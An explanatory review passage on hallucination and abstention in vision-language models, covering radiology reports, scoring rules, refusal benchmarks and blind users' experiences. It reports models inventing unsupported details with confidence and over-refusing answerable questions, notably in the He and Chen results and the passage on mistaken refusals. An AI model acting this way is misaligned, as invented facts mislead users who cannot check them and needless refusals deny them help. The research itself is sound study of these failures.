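Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, left the original training in place and corrected the model afterwards. They had GPT-4 go through 19,806 reports line by line. It kept lines with no comparison, dropped lines that consisted entirely of one, and rewrote the rest, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". Each original report and its corrected version then formed a pair for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one text over another:

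loss = −log σ( β [ log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here *x* is the X-ray and any notes that come with it, *y*⁺ is the corrected report, and *y*⁻ is the original. The model being trained assigns the probabilities *p*, and a frozen copy from before this training assigns *p*₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the model makes the corrected report more likely relative to the original.

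Most lines are the same in both reports, and many are correct. The researchers therefore also tried multiplying the log-probabilities of unchanged lines by 0.5, or by 0 so that only the changed lines had an effect. They counted comparisons by searching for keywords in the reports on 1,383 test studies. Experts also read the reports on 33 studies and looked for errors serious enough to affect a patient's care.

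| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier exam | Reports with at least one such line (%) | Reports with a major error, 33 studies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | 51.6 | 64 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on corrected reports | 1.28 | 56.0 | 61 |
| DPO, all lines weighted equally | 0.42 | 27.4 | 64 |
| DPO, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9 | 85 |
| DPO, unchanged lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2 | 70 |

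The version that removed the most comparisons also had major errors in the most reports, 28 of 33, compared with 21 for the original model. With so few reports, the difference could partly be chance, but one of the two automatic measures of clinical accuracy also got significantly worse. Weighting all lines equally looks like a better choice, because it cut comparisons by about two thirds and left the share of reports with major errors at 64%, which is still very high.

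Banerjee and colleagues conclude from the second row that better data alone can't solve the problem and that the DPO loss is necessary. But the fine-tuned model may simply have imitated its training data accurately. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the comparisons from the training reports, leaving, by the researchers' estimate, 23,169 lines with comparisons. That is about 1.2 per report, close to the 1.28 that the model produced. If so, cleaner data could have worked much better. DPO did well with the same flawed corrections, probably because it learns from the difference between the two versions of each report.

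### Supplying the missing scans

Developers can give the model the information that the text depends on, instead of cutting the text down to fit the image. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, on single images. Another copy also received other views, the reason for the exam, the technique, and any earlier scans and their reports. They then tested both copies without this context, so any comparison with an earlier scan would be unsupported.

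The share of reports with comparison words fell from 22.9% to 10.7% in the findings section and from 43.8% to 25.8% in the impression, the short summary at the end. The copy trained with context had apparently learned, to some extent, to compare only when it had something to compare. The keyword count includes words like "increased", which can describe a single image, so the true rates are probably lower. The experiment also changed several kinds of context at once, so the earlier scans may not account for the whole drop.

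There was little sign that training with context reduced accuracy. On the main clinical measure, when both copies worked without context, the copy trained with it scored between 1 point lower and 3 points higher than the copy trained without it. When given context, it scored 3 to 6 points higher than the copy that had never had any.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that deleting comparisons from training data makes a model lose the ability to describe real changes, even when it receives the earlier scan. Instead, they use a method that requires no retraining. They compare the model's internal vectors for reports with and without comparisons to find a direction that represents the habit of making comparisons, then push the vectors the opposite way while the model writes.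 A hospital could switch this off for patients who have earlier scans.

On BiomedGPT, the average probability, according to a classifier, that a report contained comparisons fell modestly, from 0.237 to 0.189, and a measure of diagnostic accuracy rose from 0.224 to 0.321. The method worked less well on LLaVA-Med, which places its visual tokens before the text as many general VLMs do, so it may not carry over easily to an assistant for everyday photos.

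Models seem to copy more than comparisons from radiologists' reports. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) includes a report in which the model MedVersa made up a statement about communication with a physician. Radiologists often record such conversations, so the model probably learned the phrase from their reports. Invented signs of disease need a different explanation, and removing references to earlier scans wouldn't prevent them. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested six VLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and five of the six invented such signs on normal chest X-rays.

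### Why guessing can pay

A model could learn from its training text what is usually printed on a frozen lasagne box and still decline to state it when the print is blurred. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead because most tests reward guessing. Their paper is about language models in general, and its examples are text questions.

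Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so guessing scores better whenever there is any chance of being right. If two models have the same knowledge but only one declines to answer when it is uncertain, the other will score higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test should state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

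p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. The table shows the effect on two guesses. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 30% sure | Expected score, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
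| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash led SimpleVQA with 52.8% of its answers right and 41.2% wrong. Under the proposed rule, it would score 11.6 points per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, and −70.8 with a penalty of 3, which is worse than a model that declined every question. Gemini might have declined more often if the instructions had mentioned a penalty, which is why the proposal requires them to mention it.

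GAMUT, the test on smart-glasses photos, already comes close to this. Suppose an answer meets nine of ten equally weighted checks, and the model could guess at the tenth. The answer scores 0.90 if it leaves the tenth out, 1.00 if it gets it right and 0.636 if it contradicts it, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 72.5%.

The argument's arithmetic is simple and correct. Kalai and colleagues also found that, of ten popular tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. It is reasonable to infer that these tests cause models to guess, but they didn't test this by training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing the results.

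Rohrbach and colleagues found that training a captioning system to maximise a standard score made it mention nonexistent objects more often. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to refuse to answer questions about unsuitable pictures, which greatly reduced such answers. Rewards and examples can therefore push a model toward guessing or away from it, but neither result shows how much of the guessing in today's commercial models comes from the way developers test them.

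### Do people prefer confident, detailed answers?

Developers also train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose the more confident answer, training will make the model sound more confident whether or not its answers are more accurate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and describes how models can learn to exploit this preference. Its evidence concerns text models.

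For VLMs, the most important preference is for length and detail. Someone comparing two answers about a lasagne might well choose the one with a baking time, especially if they can't check it against the back of the box. This is plausible, but findings about confident text answers can't establish it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also suggest preference training as a cause of the problems in their diary study, but the study wasn't designed to test that explanation. A direct test would be to show people pairs of answers about the same photo that differ only in an added fact, and count how often they choose the longer one when the fact is true, false or impossible to check.

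Recent text models usually sound sure when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. The study also included questions that left out what they were referring to, which is a little like asking about a label that isn't in the photo. When models attempted an answer anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and they first stated an assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27 of 471 cases. Preference training might produce this behaviour, but these figures don't show what caused it.

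### What cleaner training text would lose

The outside facts in training text also give models knowledge that users want. *Informative Image Captioning with External Sources of Information* (2019) objected that replacing names with general terms in Conceptual Captions leads to "severe loss of information". It restored the names from the original web pages, changing "city" back to "Los Angeles".

The objection is stronger now that newer models make most of their factual errors about pictures because they fail to recognize what is shown. A model learns to connect a building with its name from photos captioned with that name, so removing names from all captions would probably make recognition worse.

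A model can learn to recognise a landmark because it looks much the same in thousands of photos, but a photo of a pile of debris doesn't show whether it was taken on November 7 or November 8. Conceptual Captions removed both names and dates, but a filter could keep the names of things with a recognisable appearance and delete only the details that no image could support.

Cleaning captions also wouldn't remove what the language model learned about oven settings from ordinary text. Even perfectly accurate text wouldn't make its answers about them reliable. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only that training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The baking time for a small brand of lasagne may well appear on only one web page or none at all.

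van Miltenburg doesn't want to remove people's assumptions from captions either, since the captions would then be less like what people really write. He suggests that models learn separate representations of what an image shows and what people expect of it. In X-ray reporting, supplying the earlier scans did something similar by giving the model a reason to treat supported and unsupported comparisons differently.

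The developer of a food-reading assistant could try the same approach. When the photo shows the cooking instructions clearly, the training answer would include them. When the print is blurred, the developer could pair "Bake it at 190 °C for 45 minutes" with a corrected line stating that the instructions aren't readable, and train the model to prefer the correction. Success with X-rays doesn't guarantee success with packages. Because major errors rose in one version of the X-ray model, the developer would also have good reason to check the rest of each answer, including whether the model still reads the instructions when they are in focus.

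## Testing whether a model declines when the image is not enough

A developer who trains an assistant to report when cooking instructions in a photo are too blurred to read should test it on both blurred and sharp photos, to check that it still reads the instructions when they are legible. Testing only blurred photos would favour a model that always declines, which would never invent an oven setting but would be useless for cooking.

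### The procedure and the scores

The usual test has four steps:

1. Collect questions about images, including some that the image can't settle.
2. Label each question answerable or unanswerable.
3. Get the model's reply to each question and decide whether it abstained, meaning that it said the image doesn't provide the answer.
4. Compare the abstentions with the labels, and grade the answers to the answerable questions.

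The comparison gives three scores:

Abstention recall = unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions

Abstention precision = unanswerable questions declined / all questions declined

Abstention accuracy = (unanswerable questions declined + answerable questions attempted) / all questions

Suppose 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model declines 30 questions, 24 of them unanswerable. Its recall is 24/40 (60%), its precision is 24/30 (80%), and its accuracy is (24 + 54)/100 (78%). The 54 answerable questions it attempted count as correct decisions even if every answer was wrong, so the answers need a separate grade.

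These scores cover only the question the user asked. In the lasagne example, the user asks what the product is, which the photo shows, so the model gets full marks for answering. It does so even though it also gives a baking time that it couldn't have read. To catch such additions, a tester could photograph the box twice, once with the instructions in focus and once with them blurred, and ask "What is this?" and "How long do I bake it?" about each photo. With the blurred photo, a good model would answer the first question without presenting a typical baking time as the maker's, and would answer the second by saying that it can't read the instructions.

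### The VizWiz-LF experiment

Huh and colleagues ran the standard test on their 600 questions and six models from 2023. They used the original crowd workers' labels, under which 230 of the questions were unanswerable. They counted an answer as an abstention if GPT-4 had classified at least one of its sentences as an answer failure. They ran each model with its default prompt and again with an instruction to abstain from unanswerable questions, defined as those where the image was too blurry, too bright or dark, obstructed or badly framed, or where the object or text in question wasn't visible.

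In this table, the first number in each cell is the default result and the second is the result with the instruction:

| Who answered | Recall | Precision | F1 | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4V | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Gemini | 0.14 → 0.51 | 0.78 → 0.65 | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| LLaVA | 0.14 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.24 → 0.72 | 0.43 → 0.61 |
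| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.42 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0.52 → 0.64 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.16 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 0.24 → 0.65 | 0.27 → 0.54 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.10 → 0.72 | 0.63 → 0.53 | 0.17 → 0.61 | 0.25 → 0.41 |

With the instruction, Gemini's recall rose from 0.14 to 0.51, which means it declined about 117 of the 230 unanswerable questions instead of about 32, a gain of about 85. But its precision fell from 0.78 to 0.65, which means it also declined about 63 questions that the crowd had found answerable, up from about 9. The share of answerable questions it declined rose from 2% to 17%. Some of its answers to those 54 additional questions would have been wrong anyway, so the real loss was probably smaller. Whether the trade is worth it depends on the question. A wrong guess at a shirt's colour may do little harm, but a wrong guess at an expiration date could do more.

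The rise in answer accuracy probably overstates how much the answers improved. BLIP-2's score doubled, but an instruction to abstain is unlikely to have made it twice as good at reading photos. Huh and colleagues graded answers against the crowd's short answers, which for unanswerable questions are usually the word "unanswerable". If the score included those questions, as seems likely, a model could raise it just by declining more often. Accuracy on the answerable questions alone would show whether the answers themselves had improved.

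They also tried having each model review and correct its own answer, and having GPT-4 pick the most consistent of five answers. For every model except GPT-4V, the plain instruction gave a much higher F1 than either method.

The published figures for GPT-4V are inconsistent. In the paper's table of sentence roles, 59% of GPT-4V's answers to unanswerable questions contain an answer failure. Under the researchers' rule, that share should equal its recall, but another table gives its recall as 82%. For the experts and the other five models, the two figures match to within a percentage point. GPT-4V's overall abstention rate is about the same in both tables (46% and 47%), so the tables differ in which questions they count as declined. With a recall of 59%, its precision would be about 0.49 and its F1 about 0.54, barely above Qwen-VL-Chat's 0.52, so GPT-4V's clear lead before the instruction depends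 on the 82% figure.

The rule for detecting abstentions is also generous. When a user asked for an expiration date, GPT-4V's reply, "Sorry, I can't provide help with that request", counted as an abstention, though it didn't mention the photo. Experts and GPT-4V often gave a tentative guess but admitted they couldn't be sure, and those answers counted too. An answer such as "The instructions are too blurred to read, but bake it at 190 °C for 45 minutes" would also count.

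GPT-4V, Gemini, LLaVA and InstructBLIP gave more auxiliary information and explanations when told to abstain. Some of this may have been useful, such as a description of what was legible. But a developer who adds such an instruction and sees recall go up can't assume that the model has also stopped adding unsupported details.

### Who decides that a question is unanswerable?

LLaVA with the instruction almost certainly wasn't better than people who describe images for a living, even though it scored higher (an accuracy of 0.78 against 0.73). The test measures agreement with crowd workers, who had worked quickly, and the experts often disagreed with them. The experts answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd had marked unanswerable and declined 61 of the 370 that the crowd had answered. The two groups therefore agreed on 440 of the 600 questions, or 73%. The paper gives 52%, which seems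 to count only the 309 questions that both groups answered.

Several of the disagreements are easy to understand. One user asked for all the spices in a cabinet. Most crowd workers called the question unanswerable, while the expert named the jars with visible labels and said that there were others without visible labels. Both responses are reasonable, because the photo answers only part of the question. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) points out that tests of this kind score abstention as a binary choice, which doesn't account for a partial answer like the expert's. In another case, crowd workers guessed the brand of a blurry pair of shoes, mostly as Vans or Keds, while the expert said that the brand label wasn't visible, so a model that gave the expert's answer would lose a point.

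A tester can drop the contested questions. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) required at least 7 of 10 votes for each unanswerable example they took from VizWiz for training. Stricter voting gives cleaner labels but removes the borderline photos, where users most need the app to judge well.

Other tests use questions deliberately made unanswerable. *Dr. No* (2026) describes two of them. UNK-VQA swaps a noun, changes an attribute or mismatches the scene, and MM-UPD removes the correct option from a multiple-choice question or pairs the question with the wrong options or image. This makes the labels much less open to dispute, but the editing can leave traces. He and Chen trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the question and options alone, and it was right 90% of the time on MM-UPD. In TUBench, which blanks out cells in tables, a classifier that saw only the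 image could spot the altered tables more than 99% of the time. A model could therefore do well on such tests by learning to spot the edits. UNK-VQA and MM-UPD also offer "unanswerable" as an option or ask outright whether the question can be answered, which users of a food-reading app are unlikely to do.

### Poor photos that people can still read

People can recognise the product in many bad photos. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,859 product photos taken by blind and low-vision people, 729 without quality problems and 1,130 with them. They kept only photos in which sighted people could recognise the product. Four models captioned every photo, and the researchers graded all 7,436 captions by hand. A caption had to get the product, brand and variety right, so "Coke Zero" for a Diet Coke was wrong.

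| Problem with the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Llama 3.2 90B (%) | Molmo 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Several problems | 670 | 69.4 | 66.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 |
| Any problem | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

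The best model's accuracy therefore fell from 98% on clear photos to 75% on photos with problems, and to 69% on photos with several. In a statistical analysis across the four models, blur cut the odds of a correct caption by 88.3%, bad framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. These percentages look worse than the table because they measure the fall in odds, while the table shows accuracy. For GPT-4.1 alone, blur cut the odds by 93.8%, from about 61 to 1 to about 3.8 to 1, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 98% to 79%. The models also had different weaknesses, with rotation doing the most damage to Molmo and framing doing the most to Gemini.

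When the models failed, they often named a different product. One model identified a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, with the brand name out of frame, as Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three identified it as Pepsi Zero. Gemini described a blurry can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. The prompt had told the models to avoid vague language, which may have made them less likely to express uncertainty, so the study is better evidence about how well models recognize products than about whether they decline when the image is not enough.

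Poor image quality alone is a bad reason for an app to decline. If an assistant using GPT-4.1 rejected all 1,130 flawed photos, it would avoid 284 wrong captions but lose 846 correct ones. Some of the correct captions required guesswork, as when GPT-4.1 and Gemini identified a bag of Tide Pods from the letters "Tid" and "DS".

### What newer models do

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) bases its tests on a survey of 106 people. The tests include Braille, assistive devices and short videos. The preprint describes 12 models, while sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* gives the number as 13. Seven of the models scored between 7.7% and 17.7% on questions that a video didn't contain enough evidence to answer. Prompting them to express uncertainty helped little.

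Results suggest that whether a model abstains depends on what is wrong with the evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading models on 2,079 examples and found that they rarely abstained under standard prompts. They did abstain when the image or text evidence was absent, but when it was degraded, like a half-blurred lasagne box, or contradictory, they tried to interpret it anyway. On questions about the positions of objects, *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) found no model with both precision and recall above 55%.

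Whether a model declines also depends on the kind of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested models on questions with no image attached. Replies from three open models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, never mentioned that the image was missing. Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

He and Chen provide some of the newest figures, from September 2026. Their test has 300 questions about unedited photos, half of them unanswerable, mostly because a detail is too small or hidden from view. They first asked models for a concise answer and checked whether the models declined on their own. They then asked the models to judge whether each question was answerable.

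| Model | Unanswerable, declined on its own (%) | Unanswerable, recognised when asked (%) | Answerable, attempted on its own (%) | Answerable, accepted when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 97.4 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 |

These models declined fewer than a quarter of the questions they should have, but when asked to judge whether a question could be answered, they recognised most of the unanswerable ones. Miah and colleagues had found a similar gap with blank and wrong pictures, including for the larger Claude Opus 4.8. He and Chen also found that one small model's internal vectors contained information about whether a question could be answered, which the model mostly didn't act on. A simple score computed from those vectors would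 rank an unanswerable question above an answerable one about 90% of the time, even when the model was about to answer both.

There are reasons to be careful with the exact numbers. All four models are smaller ones, and their makers' best models may do better. The request for a concise answer probably discouraged caveats. Qwen models wrote the questions and checked the labels, and a person who reviewed 100 of them found 93 clearly right. The checker, Qwen3.6-27B, recognised 96.7% of the unanswerable questions when it took the test, as expected, since it had approved them. Only 1.7% of the unanswerable questions in the full set needed facts from outside the image, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model would hold back a recipe.

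The last column of the table shows the drawback of asking first. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected more than 60% of the questions that could be answered from the photos. It accepted six of the 21 answerable questions about text and symbols, so an assistant that behaved this way would be nearly useless for reading labels.

How often a refusal is a mistake also depends on how many unanswerable questions people ask. In a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, about 81% of the questions that Gemini 3.8 Flash labels unanswerable really are (its precision). Now suppose that users ask the app 1,000 questions, of which 100 are unanswerable. At the same rates, Gemini would decline about 97 of those and about 209 of the 900 answerable ones, so about two out of three refusals would be mistakes. A developer should measure the share of unanswerable questions in the app's own traffic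 before deciding how readily the model should decline.

Training can improve a model's decision about whether to answer or decline, at least on familiar material. He and Chen trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to commit to this decision before it wrote anything else, and the share of correct decisions rose from 57% to 86% on their own test, but only from 51% to 55% on UNK-VQA. A developer who trains a model on blurred packages should therefore also test it on packages that are cropped, upside down or half covered by a hand.

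### Asking for a better photo

A reply of "I can't answer that" doesn't help a blind user get the answer. For the lasagne box, a more useful reply would be: "This is a frozen spinach lasagne. The lower half of the label is out of focus, so the cooking instructions aren't readable. Try holding the phone a little farther away." The user then learns what the photo shows, what information is missing and how to take a better photo.

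A small change in a photo can be enough for a model to identify an object. Garg and colleagues describe a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, that none of four models could identify in a blurry, rotated photo that cut off half of the first letter. Three of the four identified it in a second photo, which was still blurry and just as rotated but showed the whole letter.

Blind and low-vision people want help fixing inadequate photos and often don't get it. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 of them in March 2025, and about two thirds of those who answered the question said that taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a product described. Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough. Of the 47 who commented on Be My AI's feedback about photos, 26 were positive. The others often said they learned that something was wrong but not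 how to fix it. One pointed out that many users have been blind since birth and have no idea how to correct a photo.

Seeing AI instead beeps to help the user move a product or its barcode into view before taking the picture. Fourteen people liked this guidance and 27 had mixed or negative experiences. Some found it inaccurate, and others wanted to read only a small part of the package, but the app kept steering them towards the whole package. Garg and colleagues recommend guidance about the lighting before the shot, about the camera angle during it and, afterwards, about what went wrong.

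A test of whether an assistant declines correctly should also grade the reason it gives, because a wrong reason can mislead the user. Someone who is told that a photo is blurry, when the label is actually out of frame, will hold the phone steadier and miss the label again. One method in He and Chen's comparison inserted the words "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and left the model to complete the sentence. It chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, but only 26% of its replies also had the right content, meaning a correct answer or a valid account of what was missing.

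A test should also measure the extra time and effort that unnecessary refusals create for users. Most people in the survey needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted, and nearly half said it took them two to four minutes. Each mistaken refusal adds another attempt, and some users will give up, like the woman who never got her razor's instructions into the frame. Blind and low-vision people who rated the VizWiz-LF answers also found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blur repetitive, except when the remarks explained why it couldn't answer.

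Garg and colleagues suggest that models learn *partial abstention*, which means leaving out only the details they aren't sure of. Llama read "Great Value" correctly on the blurry can of kidney beans but called it tomato soup. With partial abstention, it would have given the brand and said that it couldn't make out the contents. The user could then decide whether to take another photo or ask a person. Some users can't easily take another photo because a disability makes it hard to steady or aim the camera. For them, the legible part of a label may be all the app can provide before it sends the question to a sighted volunteer.

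## Risks to people who cannot check the image, and how they check anyway

A blind cook who hears an oven setting from an app must decide whether to believe it and, if in doubt, find a way to test it without seeing the box. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly with models from 2023 to 2025. People mainly catch errors that sound or feel wrong, so a baking time that is incorrect but typical can go unnoticed.

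### What makes an answer sound right

Huh and colleagues asked 20 BLV people and 20 sighted people to rate VizWiz-LF answers by GPT-4V, Gemini and the expert describers. Each person rated 36 answers on three-point scales. Sighted raters worked with or without the photo, and BLV raters worked with or without a crowd worker's short description of it. Sighted people who had the photo rated how correct each answer was. Everyone else rated how plausible it was, meaning how likely it was to be correct.

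Blind and low-vision raters found the answers from all three sources plausible, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1. Sighted raters who had the photo scored Gemini's answers significantly lower than the others for correctness and helpfulness, explaining that some of the information was wrong.

These groups answered different questions, so the gap doesn't show that blind people are gullible. If an app says a can holds tomato soup and nothing in the answer suggests otherwise, "plausible" is a reasonable rating. But sighted people without the photo weren't a good stand-in for blind users, because blind and low-vision raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did.

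In interviews afterwards, the BLV raters said that answers with extensive detail seemed more correct, which helped GPT-4V and the experts. Answers that admitted uncertainty seemed less correct, which hurt GPT-4V and the experts because they often mentioned that a photo was poor. Raters also trusted Gemini's answers, which were short but rarely hedged. Gemini seldom declined unanswerable questions, but its guessing did little to reduce the trust of BLV raters, who were the least able to detect a guess.

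Outside information could increase trust through both cues. A baking time, for example, adds detail, and the model usually states it without a hedge. Huh and colleagues didn't compare trust in answers with and without outside facts, so this is an inference from what the raters said.

People trusted automatic image descriptions before VLMs existed. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) observed six blind or visually impaired people reading captions. When a caption didn't fit the context of the image, participants filled in details to reconcile the two. They treated the mismatch as a gap in their own knowledge rather than a possible sign that the caption was wrong. In a hypothetical case, someone who read a post about a birthday dinner with a caption about a boat might suppose that the dinner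 was on a boat.

Six people is a small group, and the captions came from much weaker systems. But a VLM could make this kind of reconciliation easier, because its longer answers may supply the missing explanation.

### Two weeks of daily use

The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues can be used to compare trust and accuracy in ordinary life. The participants, 13 blind and 7 with low vision, submitted 551 entries between October and December 2024. All already used such apps, and the researchers had told them not to make critical decisions based only on the answers.

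GPT-4o made no errors in 91.8% of its opening descriptions. Participants went on to ask questions in 375 of the entries, 626 questions in all. The researchers judged that the photo contained enough evidence to answer 549 of them, and graded what the app did with those:

| What the app did | Questions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 311 | 57 |
| Gave an incomplete answer with nothing false in it | 35 | 6 |
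| Mixed true and false information | 43 | 8 |
| Gave only false information | 79 | 14 |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 11 |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 1 |
| Failed to respond for technical reasons | 18 | 3 |

The two rows with false information add up to 122 questions, or 22.2% of the total. But that total includes 81 questions that got no answer, and the share rises to 26% among the 468 that did. The difference is larger for text, where the 34.6% error rate is also a share of all requests, including unanswered ones. Of the 118 text requests the app answered, 54 (46%) got an answer that was at least partly false.

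Even these figures leave out cases like the blurred lasagne box, because the researchers didn't grade replies to the other 77 questions, which the photos couldn't settle. The error rate for those questions could well be higher, since GPT-4o tended to answer confidently when text was unreadable.

Participants' trust ratings for 446 entries averaged 3.76 out of 5, a little below "trustworthy". Satisfaction averaged 4.13. Only 26 of the trust ratings were in the lowest two categories, and in those cases the participant had typically found the error immediately, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese. The app's answer was no, but a friend standing nearby saw some. Without the friend, he might have eaten the cheese and given the entry a good rating.

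The average trust rating therefore reflects only the errors people discovered. It isn't obviously too high, since it covers all entries, including those where the participant read an accurate description and asked nothing further. Comparing trust ratings for entries with and without a false answer would be more informative.

In one entry, a participant setting up a printer in his home office asked whether the app could explain how to change the black ink cartridge "to a blind person". GPT-4o wrote detailed instructions, but some were inaccurate, and he challenged its false claim that the printer had built-in braille markings. The study doesn't establish why the answer mentioned braille, but the words "blind person" in the question may have made that likely regardless of what the photo showed. A blind user can check for braille by touching the printer, but can test the other instructions without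 help only by opening the printer and trying them.

A photo of a printer doesn't show how to change the cartridge, so an explanation has to draw on outside information. But Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues didn't count outside information separately, so their 22.2% also includes misread labels and misidentified objects. For the opening descriptions, they counted anything without matching visual evidence as an error, so even a true outside fact would have lowered the score.

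Very few participants set out to learn facts about something in a photo. One wanted to know the origin of a bottle of Greek alcohol he had received as a gift. Such entries made up 0.7% of all entries after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used the app. Participants rated all of them trustworthy or better, but there were too few ratings to support a general claim. A person holding the bottle would notice if the app called it a jar, but not if it named the wrong island of origin.

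Experience can also make people check less. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking the app as it kept giving accurate answers. Checking less is sensible when mistakes are rare and do little harm, but the app's mistakes included medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

### Harms that people noticed

The American Foundation for the Blind, a nonprofit, surveyed AI users in 2025. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,070 people with disabilities and 665 without. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) focuses on the 622 who used AI to describe images or read text from them, 290 of whom were blind or had low vision.

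Of those 290, 61 (21%) said the AI had made a mistake that hurt them. Among the 332 sighted users, with or without other disabilities, 29 (9%) said so. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that BLV users are worse off because they can't confirm a description by looking, and because some of them use AI for financial and medical information. BLV users also use AI much more often, with about half using it at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. More use means more errors, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from being unable to see the image.

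One participant used AI to read the directions on a tube of topical medication and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The error was obvious because topical medication is applied to the skin. The wording is typical of medicine labels, but the report doesn't establish whether the model misread the print or filled in something familiar. If it had said "apply twice a day" when the tube said once, the user would have had no reason to doubt it. The participant now confirms such readings with a human. Another participant used AI to read tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, and a person who checked the result found errors that would have caused serious filing mistakes.

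Somebody noticed in both cases, and a survey can count only the harms that respondents noticed and connected to the AI. A person who took a wrong dose and felt a little unwell might never make the connection, so the true share could be higher than 21%. However, respondents also decided for themselves what counted as being hurt.

Sixty-eight percent of disabled users rated the descriptions "mostly" or "extremely" accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. Blind people may overrate the descriptions because they can't see the errors, which would fit the VizWiz-LF ratings, but the ability to check can't be the only thing that affects these opinions. In the same survey, nondisabled users rated captions of speech higher than disabled users did, although about 90% of the disabled caption users could hear and were able to compare the captions with the sound. The two groups may also be using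 the tools for different tasks or comparing them with different alternatives.

### Checking against context, touch and sound

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, all but one totally blind, about how they check their apps' output. At the time, in September and October 2023, all 26 used Seeing AI but only seven used Be My AI, so many of the errors the participants describe come from older technology. Anyone with a phone can still use their methods of checking.

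Users do much of this checking by comparing the answer with what they already know. Text-reading software often misreads the letter *m* as *rn*, so an experienced user who hears a web address end in "dot corn" corrects it without thinking. Another participant heard of a snack called "Heetos" and concluded that it was Cheetos.

A participant who tried Be My AI in a familiar bar heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell. The participant's theory was that the model saw one tequila, assumed there must be another beside it, couldn't read the label and made up a name. That theory fairly describes the effect of a language prior. The participant caught the error only because they knew what the bar stocked, and in an unfamiliar bar the invented tequilas would have sounded as real as the others.

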